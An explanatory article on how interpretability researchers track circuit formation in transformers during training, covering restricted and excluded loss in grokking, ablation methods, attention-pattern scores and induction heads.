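# Progress measures for circuit formation in transformers: restricted accuracy, attention scores and probes

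## What does it mean for a circuit to form during training?

Progress measures are quantities that researchers compute at successive points in training to follow the growth of a mechanism inside a neural network. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the mechanism is usually a circuit, which is a set of model components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a word from earlier in a text or adding two numbers. Training starts from random weights, with no circuit, and ends with one that works. The whole model's loss and accuracy, the usual records of training, often show little of what happened in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, therefore score the parts of a circuit one at a time.

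### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and many models add a second vector for the token's position. Each position in the sequence then has a vector that the layers update, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of the terminology used here, describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Because the stream is a sum, we can ask what a single component added to it.

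Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains one or more attention heads, and a head does two separable jobs. Its query-key or QK circuit settles where the head attends. For a given position, it computes a QK score with that position and with each earlier one, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, positive shares that add up to one. The output-value or OV circuit settles what the head copies from the positions it attends to. (The word "circuit" here covers a pair of weight matrices inside one head, a smaller thing than the circuits this subject is mostly about.)

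The other kind of layer is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). It takes the vector at each position separately, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the most probable token is the model's prediction.

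### A circuit of two attention heads

In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the letters stand for items and the digits for labels. The right continuation is 0, because 0 followed A the last time. If the pairing of items and labels changes from one sequence to the next, the model cannot store the answer in its weights and has to find it in the sequence.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains how two heads in different layers do this. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token before it, so the position of 0 also has information about A, and the position of 1 has information about B. In the later layer, an induction head at the final A computes a query from A. This query matches the key at the position of 0, because that position has information about A. The head attends there and copies the 0. The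 rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Without the previous-token head, the keys at 0 and 1 contain no information about which of them followed A, so the induction head has no basis for preferring either. Without the induction head, the information about A is present at the 0's position, but nothing copies the label to the final position. A one-layer model cannot form the circuit, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), whose *What needs to go right for an induction head?* is the source of the example sequence, say only that "presumably" neither head lowers the loss alone. That caution is fair for ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues found a head that mostly attends to the current or previous token in a one-layer model, where induction is impossible, so this attention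 pattern can evidently lower the loss in other ways. On the bare task of matching items to labels, it has no other use.

### Plateaus and grokking

The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is near zero when that probability is near one. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's top prediction is correct. Gradient descent calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the average loss, then shifts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. During training, researchers save copies of the weights at particular steps, called checkpoints, to test later.

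Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on sequences like the one above. The items were images of handwritten characters, and each sequence contained two of five possible labels. Guessing at random among the five labels would give 20% accuracy. The model's accuracy leveled off at about 50%, with a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, because it had learned to consider only the two labels in the sequence and gave each equal probability. Then, within a short stretch of training, accuracy jumped to 99.99%.

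Such a flat stretch is called a plateau, and a model on a plateau has often learned a partial solution. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes a similar course for transformers that must infer from the input sequence how likely each symbol is to follow another. The models first assign every symbol the same probability, then base their predictions on how often each symbol has appeared, and then shift rapidly to the correct rule, which uses pairs of adjacent symbols. The study also found evidence that the simpler solution delays the final one.

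Grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, is a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to unseen data. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 30% of all the sums of two numbers modulo 113. Accuracy on those sums soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the data, then climbed to nearly 100%. This differs from an ordinary plateau, where the training loss itself is stuck.

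### Why a curve can stay flat while the parts improve

When an answer needs several parts to work together, improving one part adds less to overall accuracy while the others are still unreliable. Suppose there are three parts, and each works on half of all cases, independently of the others. All three work together on one case in eight. Perfecting one part raises this to one in four, perfecting a second raises it to one in two, and perfecting the third raises it to every case. Each part improves by the same amount, but the first improvement adds 12.5 percentage points to overall accuracy and the last adds 50.

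That shows that hidden progress is possible, but not that it happens. A network that searched at random until it found the solution would produce the same flat curve and sudden drop. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish hidden progress from random search.

The task is sparse parity. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network is trained on inputs and labels and must learn which k positions determine the label. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 candidate sets. The task is hard because the product over a set with three of the four correct positions matches the label on exactly half of all inputs, the same as for a set with none.

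Many standard networks still learned small versions of the task, including transformers, though less reliably. Most showed a long stretch at chance level followed by a rapid fall in error. Blind search explains these results poorly. It is most likely to succeed on its first tries, yet Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start in a million runs. Runs that shared their initial weights but saw different examples took similar amounts of time. Very wide networks, which under blind search should test many candidates in parallel, did not learn faster in proportion to their width.

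Barak and colleagues explain this through the gradient. A single neuron is active when its weighted inputs sum to more than zero. With equal weights, it is active when the +1s outnumber the −1s. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient on the weight of one input bit is, up to its sign, the correlation between this on-off pattern and the product of that bit with the label. If the bit is one of the four relevant bits, it cancels out of the label (its square is 1) and leaves a product of three bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of five bits. The on-off pattern correlates more strongly with products of three bits than with products of five, so the weights of the relevant bits receive a slightly larger gradient. These correlations are Fourier coefficients of the on-off pattern, so the difference between them is called the "Fourier gap".

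The gap is small, on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), and the noise in a small batch of examples is much larger. But the gap pushes the weights in a consistent direction, so over t steps its effect grows in proportion to t, while the effect of the noise grows only in proportion to √t. The relevant weights grow faster than the irrelevant ones, and the loss starts to change once they are larger than all of them.

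The proof for ordinary networks is narrower than the experiments. It assumes a particular random initialisation and batches so large that the relevant positions stand out after a single step, which is hardly the regime of long plateaus. For other settings Barak and colleagues computed the gaps numerically on small cases and found them of useful size. They also analysed an idealised network in which the plateau can be derived exactly. It divides the input into k groups with one relevant bit in each, forms a weighted sum of every group, and multiplies the sums. The push on each relevant weight then equals the product of the other relevant weights, so every part grows slowly for as long as its partners are weak. For three groups of 100 bits, with all weights starting at 1, their equations give roughly the following course:

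| Share of training time elapsed | Size of each relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |

At the four-fifths mark, the relevant weights are five times their original size, but accuracy has risen by three percentage points. Barak and colleagues proved that, for three or more groups, the fraction of training spent at 49% error or worse approaches one as the groups get larger. The plateau depends on the architecture as well as the problem, since some wide networks with polynomial activation functions improved steadily from the start on the same task. Training on a small fixed dataset instead of fresh examples, with a suitable penalty on large weights, produced grokking on the parity task.

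### From hidden progress to progress measures

Barak and colleagues defined a progress measure as any function of the training algorithm's state that predicts the time left until the network succeeds. One simple measure they used is the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rises while the loss is flat, and it follows a visibly different path when the network trains on noise. They noted that their definition also includes trivial cases, such as the step number in a program that works through a fixed list of candidates.

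Nanda and colleagues later set stricter requirements for a progress measure, which must vary smoothly, precede the sudden change and have a causal link to it. In a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a progress measure as a number computed on a model's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms. They add that researchers typically derive it from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. The definitions share the idea of a quantity, computed at successive checkpoints, that tracks the growth of a mechanism and often moves before the overall loss or accuracy does. Establishing whether it also causes the later jump requires separate evidence.

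The largest weight change shows that something is growing, but when a circuit has several components, we also want to know which ones are growing. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) uses seven measures, grouped into three families, on a two-layer transformer that learns to solve problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19 = ?".

Restricted accuracy is a model's accuracy when only the component or mechanism under study can determine the answer. Exoo and colleagues feed the two correct numbers directly to the final MLP and count how often the model outputs the right sum. This tests whether the component could work if the rest of the circuit were already in place.

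An attention-pattern score is a single number that measures how closely a head's attention weights match a specified pattern, such as the position that must produce the answer attending to the two numbers to be added. It tests whether the head routes information correctly on actual sequences.

Probes test whether a piece of information is available to the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read the information from the model's activations, the vectors it computes on a given input. A memory recall probe needs no training and checks whether a weight matrix maps each input embedding to its intended output.

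The three measures can give different results at the same checkpoint and all be correct. When an induction circuit is half formed, a linear probe might already recover A from the position that holds 0, while the induction head still divides its attention evenly between the two labels, leaving the model's accuracy at 50%. The head's OV circuit might by then copy labels perfectly if someone set the attention weights by hand.

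## How can one part of a network be given its own accuracy?

To score one component in the same way as a whole network, researchers leave that component as training made it and control everything around it. Let C be the component or mechanism, D a set of inputs x with correct answers y(x), and M_C an altered copy of the network in which only C can determine the answer. The restricted accuracy of C is then

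(1/|D|) × Σ 1[top answer of M_C(x) = y(x)],

where the sum runs over all inputs in D. The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the formula gives the share of inputs that C gets right by itself.

Researchers build M_C in several ways. They can run the network on ordinary inputs and delete or overwrite the other components' contributions, which is called ablation. They can also skip the earlier parts of the network and give C the input that a perfect network would have computed for it. Exoo and colleagues do this when they score the addition module of their variable-lookup model on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Researchers can also run the whole network and filter its output, keeping only what the mechanism would produce.

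The word "restricted" also has another use. Exoo and colleagues call some of their test sets "add-restricted" and "var-restricted" because these sets contain number pairs or variable positions that they left out of training. The whole model runs on these sets, so the result is a held-out-case accuracy, which measures how well the model generalizes. It can differ greatly from the restricted accuracy of one part. If a model's addition module is perfect but its attention heads fetch the wrong numbers, the module has a restricted accuracy of 100%, while the model fails on nearly every held-out case.

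### Addition as rotation

Researchers need to know what a mechanism is before they can isolate it. Nanda and colleagues identified the mechanism in the small transformer that grokked addition modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The input has three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Every training step used the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight toward zero at each step.

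The network treats addition as rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks, and choose a whole number k, called the frequency. The number a corresponds to turning the dial's hand by k marks, a times over. Adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. A sum that passes 113 has gone around the dial k extra times and ends at the same mark as its remainder, so the arithmetic wraps around without any special step. With w = 2πk/113, the network computes the answer as follows:

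1. The embedding matrix converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values to obtain cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, a matrix multiplication is enough.
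4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would pick the right answer, but only by a hair: for k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. Combining frequencies widens the gap. The trained model relied on five, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight (in the real model they differ somewhat), the totals are:

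| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| Off by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer does better than the one that is off by 16.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The model produces about 1.4 million logits across all pairs and candidates, and a weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of their variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' outputs with the formula, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, whereas removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Four more models, trained from different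 random starting weights, learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies mostly differed between models.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Nanda and colleagues turned the last two ablations into progress measures. At each checkpoint they ran the model on all 12,769 pairs. The logits for each candidate answer form a 113 × 113 grid, with values of a along one side and values of b along the other. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of waves.

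For the restricted loss, they kept the constant term and the 20 waves that belong to the key frequencies (four products of sines and cosines per frequency), set all other waves to zero, and computed the loss from the resulting logits. They also plotted restricted accuracy, the share of correct answers these logits give. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies, kept everything else, and measured the loss on the training pairs only.

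Restricted loss tests whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it alone produces correct outputs when all other components are ablated (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Excluded loss tests how much the network relies on the circuit, which much of the literature calls necessity, by measuring how much worse the network does without it. A network can have a sufficient circuit and not rely on it. For example, if it has both a working addition circuit and a memorized list of answers, either one is enough for the training pairs, so removing the circuit does no harm on those pairs. Language models have similar redundancy, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deals with backup attention heads that ablating one component at a time often misses.

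The excluded loss is measured on training pairs because memorized answers exist only for those pairs, so only there can either memorization or the circuit supply the answer. Nanda and colleagues expected memorization to be spread over many frequencies, since nothing about a list of separate facts would concentrate it in five. Removing the circuit's five frequencies should then leave memorization mostly intact. If the excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the circuit must be supplying more and more of the training answers.

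### The three phases of grokking

Plotted over training, the two measures divide the run into three phases:

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Test loss | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

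In the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the model is fitting its data without the frequencies it will later depend on. For the next 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses are flat while the excluded loss rises. The model still answers the training pairs correctly, but it increasingly computes the answers by rotation. Test loss drops sharply only in the cleanup phase, some time after the circuit has formed.

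A model can have a working circuit and still fail on new pairs, because the memorized part of the network can override the circuit. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer's logit 5 above every other. On a training pair, the memorized part might add another 10 to the right answer. On an unseen pair, it has no stored answer, so what it adds is effectively noise. If it adds 8 to a wrong answer, that answer wins by 3. Removing the noise lets the right answer win again. In the real model, keeping only the key frequencies also improved accuracy during training, and Nanda and colleagues concluded from this that the model learns to generalize before it removes the noise.

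The noise goes away because of weight decay. Memorizing thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than using one set of waves for every pair. Once the training loss is close to zero, weight decay favours whichever solution reaches that loss with smaller weights. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops sharply during cleanup. In a run without weight decay, the model never grokked and its excluded loss never rose.

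Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking, and the excluded loss supports this. But the circuit is still unfinished when grokking starts. The restricted loss only begins to fall during circuit formation, changes slope around the time grokking starts, and keeps falling through cleanup. The circuit is therefore still getting stronger while the memorized part fades, and both changes help the network give the right answer on unseen pairs.

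The pattern recurred in the four other runs. Memorization ended at around epoch 1,400 each time, but the boundaries between later phases varied. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found the same phases in a network that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. They worked out that network's algorithm, which generalizes the rotation method, and used it to define the two losses. Test performance again jumped only after the restricted loss had started to fall.

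However, the restricted loss does not always give an early signal. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted it to a simpler task, in which a network must tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. Their example run fitted its training data by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% test accuracy until about epoch 9,600. In the four runs they examined, the restricted loss stayed near chance level for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss.

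Another experiment by Lin and Wang suggests that a circuit existed before then. They briefly raised or lowered the weight decay at different points on the plateau, then restored it and recorded when the network generalized. Early on, the effects followed no stable order. From roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy, stronger weight decay consistently made it generalize sooner, and weaker weight decay delayed generalization. The network had already changed by then, but a filter on the final logits did not detect the change.

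### Zero, mean or something else

To remove a component's contribution, researchers have to replace its output with some other value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies from input to input, while zero ablation also deletes information that is constant. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. One of its connections matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens to a later attention head, and those positions are the same for every input. Under zero ablation the connection is part of the circuit, but under resample ablation it makes no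 difference. Neither result is wrong, since zero ablation treats working out the positions as part of the task and resample ablation does not.

The replacement value can also harm performance. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, where the new value misleads the rest of the network. Zeros may be a value that later layers never received in training, and a value from another input may carry that input's meaning. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that harms performance least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much harm as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and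 33% as much as the mean, so most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods came from the replacement value.

Even mean ablation, the mildest of those three, may use a vector that the network never produces on any real input, because it averages many outputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection but still uses mean ablation, partly because patching in activations from other inputs had given good scores to circuits that looked unsatisfactory on inspection.

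The choice of ablation method can greatly change a restricted accuracy. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a proposed circuit of 48 of the 152 nodes in a model that adds five-digit numbers. The circuit keeps 94% of the model's accuracy with mean ablation of the other nodes, but 62% with resample ablation. A random set of 48 nodes keeps none under either method, which is good evidence that the circuit is real, but no single percentage describes how well it works.

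The Fourier filter avoids this problem. Over the full grid of pairs, every wave except the constant term averages to zero, so setting a wave to zero is the same as setting it to its mean. The two operations differ elsewhere in the model, and Nanda and colleagues tried both when they tested whether the path that carries the residual stream around the MLP matters. Removing the path raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the mean, but didn't change the accuracy in either case.

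### Accuracy or loss, and on which inputs

In that last result, the model became less confident in the right answers, but accuracy didn't reflect the change because those answers still ranked first. A more extreme case comes from Chughtai and colleagues, who also trained transformers on addition modulo 113. Restricting the models to the terms of the proposed algorithm raised the average loss from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.02, a factor of about 80,000. Yet a loss of 0.02 corresponds to a probability of 98% for the correct answer, so accuracy might hardly change. On the task with five objects, the same kind of restriction lowered the loss. Depending on the task, a filter may remove only noise or also something useful, and loss is a better guide than accuracy to which has happened.

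Accuracy can also overstate what a mechanism can do. The Fourier filter processes the logits for all 12,769 pairs together and in effect averages over pairs with the same sum. A lookup table that contained only the right answers for the 30% of pairs in the training set would therefore have a restricted accuracy close to 100%, although it cannot add. About 34 of the 113 pairs with a given sum are in the table, all with the same answer. After filtering, that answer has the highest logit for nearly every pair with that sum, including those not in the table.

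The restricted loss would reveal the table, because filtering shrinks the right answer's lead to about a fortieth of its original size and leaves the loss near chance level. The excluded loss would hardly change, since the table does not depend on the key frequencies. So for the grokking model, restricted accuracy alone is weak evidence of an early circuit, and the main evidence comes from the two losses.

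An accuracy threshold adds a further distortion. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) scores small sets of attention heads at successive checkpoints. Over the last five checkpoints, from 200,000 to 400,000 steps, the model's own accuracy stayed at about 99%, while the best pair of heads scored between 93.7% and 96.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the number of heads needed was two at the first of these checkpoints, three at the next three and two at the last, even though the circuit may not have changed.

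Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied grokking on the sparse parity task with a network of 1,000 hidden neurons. In the finished network, six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce the predictions. They ran these neurons alone at earlier checkpoints and counted how often the output matched the full network's output on test inputs. The neurons matched the full network on every test input at the moment of grokking, while the remaining neurons came to match it less often.

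But agreement with the full network doesn't measure accuracy. Before grokking, the full network was guessing on test inputs, so a small set of neurons that already implemented the correct rule would have agreed with it only about half the time. The early Fourier circuit would also have scored poorly on agreement for unseen pairs, because it was right where the full model was wrong.

A score also needs something to compare it with. Removing any large part of a network does some harm, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, remove a random set of components of the same size and type and compare the damage. Their measure of necessity is

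(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

Even a clearly positive value does not prove that the circuit is specific to its task. One study tested five language models on six tasks, including addition and questions about science. With one of its two methods for finding circuits of attention heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of the circuits shared the same MLPs. A random control would not have revealed this, because a random set is unlikely to include the parts that every task needs.

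### What ideal inputs leave out

Ablation and filtering both use values the network computed from a real input. Ideal inputs replace those values, so the score measures how well a component could do if the rest of the network fed it correctly. Suppose an addition module has a restricted accuracy of 99% on ideal inputs, but attention delivers both correct numbers on only 10% of sequences. The model then answers only about 10% of sequences correctly. Even after the attention improves, the module might contribute little if another part of the network produces the same answers with larger logits. Testing the module on ideal inputs would not reveal this, so detecting it requires removing the module from the running model.

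The score can also be too low, because researchers usually design the ideal input after studying the finished network. Early in training, attention may be spread over several positions, so the module receives the right numbers mixed with other material. A module adapted to such mixtures could help the model at that stage and still do badly on clean inputs. The Fourier filter has the same problem, since it is based on the finished model's key frequencies and would miss a circuit that briefly used others.

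One safeguard is to compare the ideal input with the real one. In the finished variable-lookup model, Exoo and colleagues found that the vector entering the final MLP points in almost the same direction as the ideal vector they constructed, so the module's restricted accuracy of 99.94% is a fair description of what it does in that model. At an earlier checkpoint the two vectors might not align, because the real one depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to at that point in training.

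## How is an attention pattern turned into a score?

Whether an attention head gives the rest of a circuit the right input depends on which positions it attends to. On a sequence of T tokens, a head produces a T × T table of attention weights. The entry A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. Each row sums to one, and A(i, j) is zero when j comes after i.

To turn the table into a score, researchers list the entries where a head with a particular job should put its attention, then average them:

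score = (1/|P|) × Σ A(i, j),

where the sum runs over the set P of chosen pairs (i, j).

### Three scores on "A 0 B 1 A"

Suppose a head in the first layer produces these weights (the numbers are invented):

| From | to A | to 0 | to B | to 1 | to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | | | | |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | | |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | |
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

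A previous-token head should attend from each position to the one before it, so its score is the average of the entries just below the diagonal:

previous-token score = (1/(T−1)) × Σ A(i, i−1), for i from 2 to T.

Here that gives (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.60)/4 = 0.75.

An induction head should attend from a repeated token to whatever followed its earlier occurrence. The average weight on those positions is the prefix-matching score. In this sequence only the final A is a repeat, so the score is a single entry, A(5, 2), the attention from the final A to the 0. Singh and colleagues instead subtract the attention to the wrong label:

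induction strength = A(5, 2) − A(5, 4).

The difference between the two scores matters most when the circuit is half formed. These are invented final rows for a second-layer head at two checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | to A | to 0 | to B | to 1 | to A | Prefix-matching score | Induction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Later | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

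At the earlier checkpoint, the head barely distinguishes between the two labels, as on the 50% plateau, so its induction strength is close to zero. Its prefix-matching score, however, is already more than half its later value. The subtraction used to calculate induction strength only works if the task has an obvious wrong answer, which ordinary text usually lacks.

### Repeated random tokens

For language models, Olsson and colleagues therefore compute the prefix-matching score on artificial input. They draw random tokens and repeat the whole list. If the list r₁, …, r_N appears twice, the second copy of token i is at position N + i and should attend to position i + 1:

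prefix-matching score = (1/(N−1)) × Σ A(N+i, i+1), for i from 1 to N−1.

In a random list, only the repetition makes one token a better target than another, whereas in ordinary text a head could attend to a word because it would plausibly come next, without matching anything.

The test sequences vary between papers. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times and averaged across 10 such sequences. They put a start-of-sequence token in front because some heads that matched prefixes in real text scored oddly low without one. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses 50 tokens repeated once and averages across 40 sequences, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages across 1,000.

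### Scores from the weights alone

All of these scores require running the model on some input, but another kind uses only the weight matrices. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring the rescaling between layers, the QK score is a sum of terms, one for each route by which information can reach the query and the key. For an induction head, the important route starts at a token b, passes through a previous-token head, and ends in the key of the next position. Multiplying the matrices along this route gives a table W, with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. W(a, b) is how much this route adds to the QK score when the current token is a and the token before the attended position is b.

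An induction head needs large values on the diagonal of W, where a and b are the same token. Olsson and colleagues add up the diagonal entries to get the trace, which equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. A large positive trace means that queries tend to match positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. But the trace ignores the entries off the diagonal. If every entry of W were 3, the trace would be the same as if only the diagonal entries were 3, but the head would have no preference for the right position.

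Computing W takes no input data, though the published score uses a little, because Olsson and colleagues combine the tables for all earlier heads, weighting each by that head's previous-token score on a sample text. In their small models without MLPs, the result agreed well with the prefix-matching score. But the trace covers only one way of building an induction head. In GPT-2 they saw signs of another, in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the later head attends one position further along. Such a head could have a high prefix-matching score and a low trace.

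### Induction heads across 34 language models

Olsson and colleagues tracked these scores during the training of 34 transformers. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the large ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They had 200 checkpoints for each small model and about 15 for each large one.

They compared the head scores with a measure of the whole model, which they call the in-context learning score:

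in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50,

averaged over 10,000 pieces of text. The more negative it is, the more the model benefits from the extra 450 tokens of context. In models with at least two layers, the benefit rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A benefit of 0.4 means that the correct token gets, on a typical example, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. It then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in small and large models alike.

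In the same window, prefix-matching scores rose and the loss curve had a visible bump. The one-layer model showed none of these changes. Predictions for individual words were also consistent with these changes. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

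That the two rise together does not show that one causes the other. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j−1),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key now contains information about the preceding token, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, the one-layer model went through the transition, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than before.

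They also removed heads one at a time. In the small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They consider the same experiment only suggestive for models with MLPs, and they did not run it on the large models. The evidence for the large models is mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at about the same time in training. That timing is based on few checkpoints, and another ability that depends on combining layers could have appeared in the same period.

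Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the wider claim by training a one-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for copying. They left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the data. At step 5,000, this model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. By the end of training, it did about as well as the normal model (19.5% against 20.6%) on 34 tasks that require generating an answer instead of copying it, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples. Yet its in-context learning score never showed the sudden jump. The jump also disappeared in the normal model when they computed the score only on tokens that copying could not predict.

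So the difference between tokens 500 and 50 mostly measures copying, and is expected to improve when copying heads form. Olsson and colleagues' finding that the two happen at the same time still holds, but it is weak evidence that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning in general.

### Four measures around one sudden jump

A much smaller model allows a closer look at what happens before the jump. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, used sequences like "A 0 B 1 A", but with eight item-label pairs before the target item. The items were random vectors, and each sequence used eight of 32 possible labels. Most training sequences had new items with randomly assigned labels. The model had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier that turned the final vector into a label.

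Accuracy on new items rose slowly at first and then jumped to nearly 100%. The attention patterns looked unstructured during the slow phase, even though accuracy was rising. Reddy suspected that the network had learned to pick one of the eight labels in the sequence at random, which would raise accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. He tested this with four measures, averaged over 1,000 sequences. In the table, A₁ and A₂ are the attention weights in the two layers, q is the target's position and c is the position of the correct label. The third column gives the value for a network that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions, or guesses at random among the 32 labels.

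| Measure | Formula | Value by chance | When it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-label accuracy | share of predictions that are among the eight labels in the sequence | 0.25 | slow phase |
| Target-labels association | Σ A₂(q, j) over all label positions j | 0.47 | slow phase |
| Item-label association | average of A₁(i, i−1) | 0.15 | at the jump |
| Target-item-label association | A₂(q, c) | 0.06 | at the jump |

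The network first learned to answer with a label from the sequence, and the target's attention shifted to the labels as a group. Then the previous-token pattern in the first layer and the attention to the correct label in the second layer appeared together. This order was nearly identical in six runs from different starting weights.

Reddy then tested whether the early changes were necessary for the later ones. He replaced the two attention layers with a model that has three adjustable numbers. They control how strongly each token attends to the previous one, how strongly the target attends to labels whose preceding item matches it, and how strongly the target attends to labels in general. This model made the same jump even with the third number fixed at zero, so the jump does not require attending to labels in general.

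Learning to guess among the labels in the sequence seems to help. When Reddy used only eight labels, so that every sequence contained all of them, this guessing brought no benefit and the slow phase disappeared. Only two of six runs solved the task, while the other four improved slowly and got stuck on a poorer solution.

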